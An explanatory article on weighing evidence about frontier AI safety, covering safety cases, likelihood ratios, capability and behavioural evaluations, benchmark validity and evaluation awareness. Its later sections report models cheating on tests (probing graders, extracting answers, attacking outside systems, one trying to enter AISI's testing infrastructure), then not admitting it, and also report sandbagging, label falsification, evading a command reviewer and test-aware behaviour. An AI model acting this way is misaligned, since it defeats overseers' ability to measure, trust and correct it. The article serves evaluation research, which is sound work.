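# Evidence about AI safety: system tests, company statements, independent audits and incident reports

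## Safety claims and what would count as evidence for them

Evidence about AI safety is the information that developers, regulators, customers and the public use to judge whether an AI system will cause harm. Most of the debate now concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best current capability. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out tasks on computers by themselves. The four main kinds of evidence are tests of the system, statements by the company that built it, audits by outsiders, and reports of things that went wrong. None yet gives the assurance that people expect in older safety-critical industries. Computer scientists cannot offer robust, quantified guarantees that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a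 research review with contributions from more than 100 experts.

### From a question to a claim

Nobody can say whether an AI system is safe until someone specifies which harm the question is about, who will use the system, and for how long. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer has to specify. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy (the models, the software around them, and the people who review flagged outputs) and the setting in which all this will run. It then replaces the vague promise that nothing terrible will happen with specific claims, such as that nobody will copy the model's weights off the server. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model. The developer also sets a deployment window, after which someone has to make the safety argument again. Finally, it sets a threshold,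 say 0.1%, and the estimated probability of a catastrophe within the window must stay below it. Clymer and colleagues want lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

A safety claim is a statement that a given system, in a given use and period, will not cause a given harm above a stated level. The whole argument for such a claim is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

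A single safety worry usually involves several claims. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses the example of the fear that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon. This could mean that the model can write technically sound protocols for dangerous agents, which a tester can check with biology questions. It could also mean that the model actually helps an attacker plan, which a tester can check by comparing how long people take to plan with and without it. A model can do well on the biology questions but make no difference to planning, perhaps because the same information is easy to find elsewhere. Both measures are proxies, since no tester carries out the attack.

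### Four different claims

A developer who says that a harm will not happen may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The developer may mean that the model cannot do the harm, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how a user or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them. The team then designs stand-in tasks that any model able to carry out the real plan could pass. Testers train the model on those tasks, and it still fails. For the argument to hold, the training must draw out what the model can do, the model must not gain the ability later in the window, and the red team must be about as inventive as the model's future users. The last condition is the least secure, because users keep connecting models to new software after testing ends.

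Or the developer may mean that the model could do the harm but would not. To support this claim, testers watch how the model behaves in a wide range of circumstances and argue that it will go on behaving the same way. Clymer and colleagues call this trustworthiness and describe two ways it can fail. Users may together put far more effort than the testers did into finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's refusals. Deployment may also expose the model to inputs that were too rare to appear in testing. A model might also behave well only until it has a better opportunity to misbehave, and good behaviour in an ordinary test cannot rule that out.

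A third kind of safety claim is that safeguards would stop the harm. For example, a model might be able to develop a weapon if it had unrestricted internet access, but monitoring might prevent it. To test this claim, evaluators assume the worst about the model and its users and have a red team look for the best way to get past the safeguards. If the red team fails, the result applies only to the safeguards tested, so the claim no longer holds if someone copies the model to an unmonitored server.

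The remaining claim is that the company would notice any harm that begins and act to limit it. The evidence for this is about people and procedures, such as who watches the logs, how fast they act, and whether they can shut the system down. Clymer and colleagues do not give this claim a separate category (their fourth is deference, in which trusted AI advisers vouch for other AI systems), but they recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and withdraw approval when it fails. By itself, the claim offers little assurance against harm that is over in an hour or that nobody can undo.

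"Cannot" is the easiest of the four to support with existing methods. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases would probably rely on it. They would need other arguments once models crossed dangerous thresholds, but the methods for those arguments were not well established. This shift has begun in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Those developers no longer claimed "cannot" with confidence and relied mainly on "would not" and "safeguards would stop it".

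### Four kinds of evidence

In a system test, testers give a model set tasks and record what it does. Developers run these tests, as do outside groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer decides which of its own results to publish, and its terms of access often give it a say over whether outsiders publish theirs. A company statement is anything a developer publishes about its own systems and precautions, such as a system card, which is released with a model and reports its tests and safeguards. The company decides what to include. An independent audit is a check of a developer's claims and practices by an outside body that can see non-public information. The auditor writes the findings, but its agreement with the company typically determines how much of them others can read. An incident report is a record of an event in which an AI system caused, or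 nearly caused, harm. A company, victim, journalist or official may write one, but unless a law requires disclosure, whoever knows of the event decides whether to tell others.

### How far an observation should move anyone

A result can be perfectly consistent with a safe system and still be worthless as evidence, because an unsafe system would have produced it too. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of the observation if the system is safe, divided by the probability of the same observation if the system is unsafe. A ratio above 1 supports the safety claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 tells nobody anything. To apply it, one writes one's prior confidence as odds and multiplies:

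odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone is 80% confident that a system is safe, or odds of 4 to 1. The system then takes a test that 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones pass. A safe system is about 1.58 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.95 / 0.60), so a pass raises the odds to about 6.3 to 1. It is only 0.125 times as likely to fail (0.05 / 0.40), so a failure lowers the odds to 1 to 2. If there is no test, and the company issues a reassuring statement that it would have issued whether or not the system was safe, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

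| Observation | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system passes the test | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | about 86% |
| The system fails the test | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | about 33% |
| The company issues its statement | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

A pass raises confidence that the system is safe by six points, while a failure lowers it by about 47. Even if every safe system passed the test, a pass would raise confidence only to 87%. The main limit on the value of a pass is the share of unsafe systems that also pass. If that share fell from 60% to 20%, a pass would raise confidence to 95%. Keeping the chance of being wrong after a pass to one in a thousand would require a test that fewer than 4 in 1,000 unsafe systems pass.

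The figures are invented, and in real cases nobody can look up the 60%, because measuring it would take a large number of frontier models that everyone already knew to be unsafe. People have to argue for an estimate instead, so two experts who agree on what happened in a test can still disagree on what it means. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is a reason to put the figure higher. One also can't simply multiply the ratios of several tests, because the flaw that lets an unsafe system pass one test may let it pass the others.

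### Three questions to ask of any item

Without numbers, a reader can still get at the likelihood ratio by asking three things:

1. What would we have seen if the system were unsafe?
2. Who was able to see it?
3. Would they have told us?

To judge evidence for a safety claim, one should first ask how likely an unsafe system would be to produce the same evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Yet a vehicle with a one in ten chance of loss on every flight would survive nine flights about 39% of the time. The clean record was therefore some evidence of safety, but much less than it seemed. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that the risk may still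 be high when a red team finds nothing, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

Very often, only the developer can see the evidence relevant to a safety claim. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders who report no problem with the public version have not examined these internal systems.

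The answer to the last question depends on incentives. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot for web browsing that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. The public heard about this because users saw it happen, but only Microsoft could explain which technical and institutional choices had led to it. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft patched the problems and never published a report.

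Even an honest test provides weaker evidence when the tester withholds results. If the tester in the table's example never announces a pass and publishes only half of the failures, a reader who hears nothing should raise their confidence from 80% to about 83%, not 86%, because the tester may have withheld a failure. If the tester would publish no failures at all, the reader should stay at 80%.

### Who has to prove what

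Suppose the evidence leaves a careful person 86% confident that a system is safe. Whether the company may release it then depends on who has the burden of proof. The company may release it if evaluators have to show danger, because they found none, but not if the company has to show safety with 95% confidence.

Critics say current practice mostly works in the first way and should work in the second. The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* gives three reasons. The possible losses, up to human extinction, are far larger than the gain from having a safe system a few years sooner. Tests may never become good enough to catch every dangerous property, especially in a model with an incentive to hide it. And developers have more money, expertise and access than any auditor, so they are better placed to produce the proof. The essay uses the US Food and Drug Administration as the example to follow,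 since it requires a drug company to do the research and get approval before selling a drug.

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes a harsher argument. It argues that organisations that test models have made things worse, because their work assumes that companies may carry on until a third party demonstrates danger, and because they rely on those companies for access. The essay also quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which states that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" A completed test by the institute therefore does not certify that a system is safe.

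Readers who replied to the essay made some good points. Several AI laws already exist, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. In common-law countries an activity is lawful until legislators restrict it, so the public does have to make its case first. American drug law developed in stages, and makers had to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, only from 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster. One reply added that a law is easier to pass when bodies that can test models already exist to enforce it.

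A harder problem for the critics is that nobody knows how to meet the burden of proof they propose. *Shifting the burden of proof* concedes that there are no concrete answers yet about what evidence would be enough. If the standard is proof beyond doubt, and quantified assurance is out of reach, the rule amounts to a ban on frontier development. Some critics want a ban, but that differs from drug-style approval, which drug companies regularly obtain. Clymer and colleagues suggest a middle option, in which the reviewer reads a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears two sides.

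Some developers now support legal safety requirements for their work. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called in September, on behalf of OpenAI, for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Such requirements could still either make developers prove that a model is safe or make others prove that it is unsafe.

### Evidence before rules, or rules to get evidence

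Whoever proposes a rule also bears a burden of proof. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

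Casper and colleagues think that demanding strong evidence makes the dilemma worse. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and the industry pays for much of the research. They also note that in 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that opponents of climate policy later argued in much the same way. This history shows that an industry can use calls for evidence to stall, but not that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating those who ask as one camp.

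Casper and colleagues' most useful step is to separate substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay these. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by making them register models, assess risks, pay for outside assessments, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. Thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules now, since they cost less and produce the missing information. This distinction narrows the disagreement with *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), an article by seventeen researchers that Casper and colleagues criticise at length. *A Path* asks for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal", and it also calls for incident reporting and monitoring.

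Governments have taken some steps in this direction. Casper and colleagues found that in February 2025, only the EU among seven jurisdictions had enacted incident reporting for frontier developers, and none fully required independent risk assessments. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the EU and the United States had called for measures to produce evidence faster and had begun to put them in place, but cautioned that the new frameworks were too recent to judge how useful they would be.

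The value of a risk assessment as evidence depends largely on what the rules make companies write down. If a safe developer and an unsafe one would file the same assessment, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it doesn't help tell them apart, however long it is. Casper and colleagues recognize this danger, and note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put hazards in writing because the documents may turn up in court. They propose requiring the documents and showing them to people with a reason to find fault. Regulators would read them unredacted, the public would get a redacted version, and courts could compare one developer's documents with those of its competitors.

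## Tests of what a model can do

A capability evaluation measures the best performance testers can get from a model. Developers use these tests to support the claim that a model cannot cause a particular harm, or to find out that they can no longer make that claim.

### From a threat to a conclusion

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who would cause the harm and by what steps. If the fear is that an amateur could use a model to break into a hospital's network, the evaluators write down what that person would have to do and which steps are hard for them now. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, warns that without this detailed work nobody can translate test results into an assessment of risk.

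The evaluators then choose a proxy task to stand in for the attack. In cybersecurity this is often a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model breaks into a simulated computer to find a hidden string of characters. The proxies have to cover the whole threat model. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how much the model would help in another.

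In the next step, elicitation, testers rewrite the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks and find ways round its refusals. They also build scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, manage files and try again after an error. If testers develop these methods on the tasks they later score, they will overestimate the model's ability, so AISI uses separate sets of tasks for development and scoring.

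Scoring is easy when a task has a clear pass or fail, such as finding a hidden piece of text (the "flag") in a hacking exercise. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking guide. Testers compare a second model's marks with those of human experts, then use that model to mark the answers. A score means little without a baseline, such as how well novices or specialists do on the same tasks.

The evaluators then compare the score with a threshold, the level at which the developer or a government is supposed to act. Ideally they set the threshold beforehand, so that nobody can move it after seeing the result. AISI said it was still working towards this.

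The last step is to draw a conclusion about risk, as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered whether the model could automate AI research, or copy itself and operate outside anyone's control. It measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated this at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. The measurement is only part of the argument, because it takes a good deal of reasoning to get from results on software tasks of a few hours to the conclusion that a model cannot automate AI research.

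### Why a failure proves less than a success

A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but a failing score doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A test can greatly underestimate what a model can do if the model has poor scaffolding. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory bug. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

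Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything the model can do. After release, users may train the model further or connect it to new tools. A model that has some parts of a dangerous skill may learn the rest from material in its prompt.

Test results for one model also can't be safely applied to the next. Several developers rely on a "safety buffer" in their safety frameworks, hoping that a milder precursor ability will appear before a dangerous one and leave time to act. But a single advance could produce both at once. Barnett and Thiergart worry most about a model that pursues its own aims, because it might use abilities that human testers didn't find or deliberately underperform on the test (sandbagging).

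Barnett and Thiergart give part of the reply themselves. If the danger is misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model; they don't have to find everything it could ever do. Testers can also have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it for the dangerous task. If the model still fails, a less well-equipped attacker will probably fail too.

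OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds a check on whether the score is still rising as testers let the model use more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). In one AISI test on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. A score that levels off is better evidence of a limit to the model's ability, although new scaffolding could make the score rise again.

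Developers can also leave a margin by acting when a model's score is still well below the level they consider dangerous. The margin has to cover what the testers missed and what users will discover before the next test. For GPT-4 Turbo, it would have needed to be very large, because better scaffolding multiplied the score by fourteen on the first attempt.

The reply works for the narrow claim that amateurs will not get dangerous help from this model over the next few months, as long as nobody steals its weights. It is much weaker when the attacker is a state with its own experts, and it fails once attackers have the weights and can train the model themselves. It also takes time that testers often lack. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release.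 A voluntary standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### How much a clean record proves

Many safety claims are about how often something goes wrong, and here the arithmetic is exact. Suppose testers run a system n times and see no failures. If the chance of failure on each run is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

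(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If people use the system a million times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't establish that. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 1,000 trials about 90% of the time and then fail about 100 times a day. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day. Driverless-car companies face the same problem, with miles driven in place of trials.

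A model that fails at a harmful task in every test may still succeed for an attacker, who can also try many times. After 100 failed attempts, the model's chance of success on each attempt could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. A 3% chance is much more worrying if an attempt costs a dollar than if it costs a million dollars.

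All of this assumes that the trials are a random sample of the uses. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about test scores, which support predictions about other questions from the same set but not about tasks outside it. If 1% of real uses involve a kind of request that the testers never thought of, and the system fails on a tenth of those, it could pass any number of trials and still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. Attackers make failures more common because they look for the requests that cause them.

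The trials must also be independent. If a tester runs 50 prompts 20 times each and the system responds to a given prompt the same way every time, the 1,000 runs count as only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6%.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Barnett and Thiergart's lower bound applies to the model's own performance in the test. A person using the model may achieve less than its scores suggest. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with the largest public randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that filter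 dangerous content switched off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

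The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the low rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it would have missed a doubling about 64% of the time. If models made no difference, the trial would have found no significant difference about 95% of the time. That result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely (0.95 / 0.64) if models don't help as it is if they double the odds. Compared with a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the ratio is about 3.5.

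Other results in the trial suggest that models may have helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. The group with models also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked at a higher rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

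The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models available that summer. It also shows a gap between test scores and practical use. Leading models were outperforming experts on written biology tests, yet both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, errors a novice may not notice. But the participants also weren't skilled at getting the most out of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and since then the models have improved and people have become more experienced with them.

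### When the model cheats

A model's success on a test proves its ability only if the model did the task, and evaluators increasingly find that models succeed without doing it. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem within the expected limits.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same scaffolding. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's time horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

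| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The long end of the scale was uncertain anyway, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the current version of the test and had estimated the times for the rest.

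METR does not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the other scores, and the trend would be a poor guide if this model departed from it.

Cheating occurs in more than one model and on more than one set of tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it covered tried to cheat on the institute's capture-the-flag challenges without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked computers outside the exercise, and some probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute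 tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

These are rates of attempts, and are probably too low because AISI used another AI model to search the records, which may have missed some. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. In the most striking case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage, but thinks the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

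When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures, but it can't be sure because a cheat that nobody noticed would look like a success.

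Reading the transcripts can change a result greatly. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. Reviewers shouldn't simply discard the cheating, though, because a model that breaks into the software that grades it has shown some skill at hacking, even if the task was about something else.

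### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A score can mislead even when the model solves every task honestly, if the tasks don't measure the ability the test is named for. Such a test lacks what researchers call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and explains its two basic checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give less similar ones (discriminant validity).

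Many AI benchmarks are published without evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark articles and found that 53.4% offered such evidence. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks presented as measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. A good score on one therefore can't stand in for the others, though the differences don't prove that any of the benchmarks is bad, since "bias" or "refusal" can reasonably mean several things. Rankings on one bias score, BBQ-accuracy, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those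 on other bias tests. Companies often report only this bias score with a new model, so they may report progress on bias when the model has mainly got better at reasoning.

The clearest recent example of a faulty test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after experts had screened a larger set for faults. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI uses progress on such tasks to track dangerous capabilities. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best scores rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

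OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they judged 59.4% of the problems faulty. Some tests required details missing from the description, such as a specific function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 138 were the problems most likely to have faults, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The faulty problems still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, so a model without access to the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%.

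OpenAI also found that leaked answers were raising the scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of them from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Because faulty tests were lowering the scores at the same time, nobody could work out the models' real ability from the total.

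OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. In July it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% were sound, the model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the total. One likely reason is that weak tests accept incomplete work. Another is copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

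OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it published examples of the faults that outsiders can check, and in the second audit it contradicted its earlier advice. The two audits also show that the faults are hard to spot in advance, since three experts had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release.

### What capability tests establish best

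Capability tests are most useful when they disprove a developer's claim that a model can't do something. If a model breaks into a simulated network and a reviewer confirms that it did so without a shortcut, the test has shown that the model can do it, even if other tasks in the set were faulty or the testers had only a week. Such a result can trigger safeguards even if nobody knows how much more the model could do.

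Capability tests can also be used to compare models. If evaluators hold the tasks, tools and budget fixed, they can often establish that one model does better than another under those conditions, even if the scores understate what both can do. The comparison is unreliable when one model cheats more than the other, was trained on more of the answers, or needs scaffolding that the evaluators didn't provide.

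Claiming that a model can't do something takes much more evidence than claiming that it can. A developer has to specify the kind of attacker it has in mind, show that its testers were better equipped than that attacker, report whether the score was still rising when they stopped, and say how long the result should be considered valid. Even a perfect capability test would not show what a model does with its abilities when nobody is pushing it to use them.

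## Tests of how a model behaves

A behavioural evaluation measures what a model tends to do. Testers put the model in a situation where it could lie, break a rule or cause damage, and record how often it does. Developers use the results to support the claim that a model would not cause a given harm even if it could.

### How testers stage a situation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, describes several such tests. In one, the model is partway through an office task, and a second model that reviews commands for safety has just blocked one of its commands. The model can stop, look for a safer method, retry nearly the same command, or exploit a gap in the reviewer's settings. OpenAI counts a retry or an exploit as a failure.

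Much of the model's environment in these tests is artificial. Another model may play the user, and a simulator may make up the tools' replies so that the model can't damage anything. A grader then reads the record of the test and decides whether the model misbehaved. The grader is usually a model too, because there are too many records for people to read.

How answers are graded can change a test's result. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the framing of a harmful request affects how often models comply. They found a significant effect in 1 of 140 comparisons when they classified the answers by keyword, and in 21 of 140 when a language model graded them.

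OpenAI compared Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in these situations among others:

| Situation | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer has refused a command | Retrying it or getting round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| An error or policy notice blocks the task | Looking for a way round the block | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise, with an easier target planted outside it | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
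| A message board carries improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Unauthorised purchases, data leaks and similar | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the tests in the top two rows after Astra's training ended, so the model can't have been trained on them. That makes them better evidence that its good behaviour carries over to new situations. The rates don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because the testers designed the situations to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI also cautions that a rate of zero on two planted targets does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

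### Why the model has to act the same outside the test

In a capability test, it doesn't matter if the model knows it is being tested, provided that it tries its best. A behavioural test depends on the further assumption that the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass just as a safe model would, so a pass does little to distinguish the two (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

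Simple arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation for a test. Then:

measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task before release. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra may falsify labels less often when it suspects a test. Across Apollo's tests, its written reasoning included the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort. If Astra never falsifies labels when it suspects a test, and it suspected one in half of all runs, its rate in the other runs would be 0.34%. If it suspected one in 99% of runs but often didn't write this down, the rate in the others would be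 17%.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

A test can also overstate how often a model misbehaves, because the model may misbehave after working out that nothing in the test is real. Correcting a measured rate would require knowing whether the model can tell a test from real use, whether it says so, and whether it then behaves differently. Researchers know much more about whether models can tell the difference than about what they do as a result.

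### Whether a model can tell

Researchers usually check whether a model can tell tests from real use by showing it records of conversations from both and asking which is which. They score the answers by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 records, drawing on 13 benchmarks of the kind developers report in system cards. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that works well on one model may work badly on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored higher than its predecessors.

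Open models, whose weights anyone can download, do worse. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 of them on 500 conversations and found that 24 beat chance. The best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people on the same kind of task. Size mattered less than instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The two studies used different records, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

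Much of this detection may be only format recognition. Nayan and colleagues also tested models on real requests laid out like a benchmark and test questions written casually. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. Style also matters. Every model that Li and colleagues asked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models.

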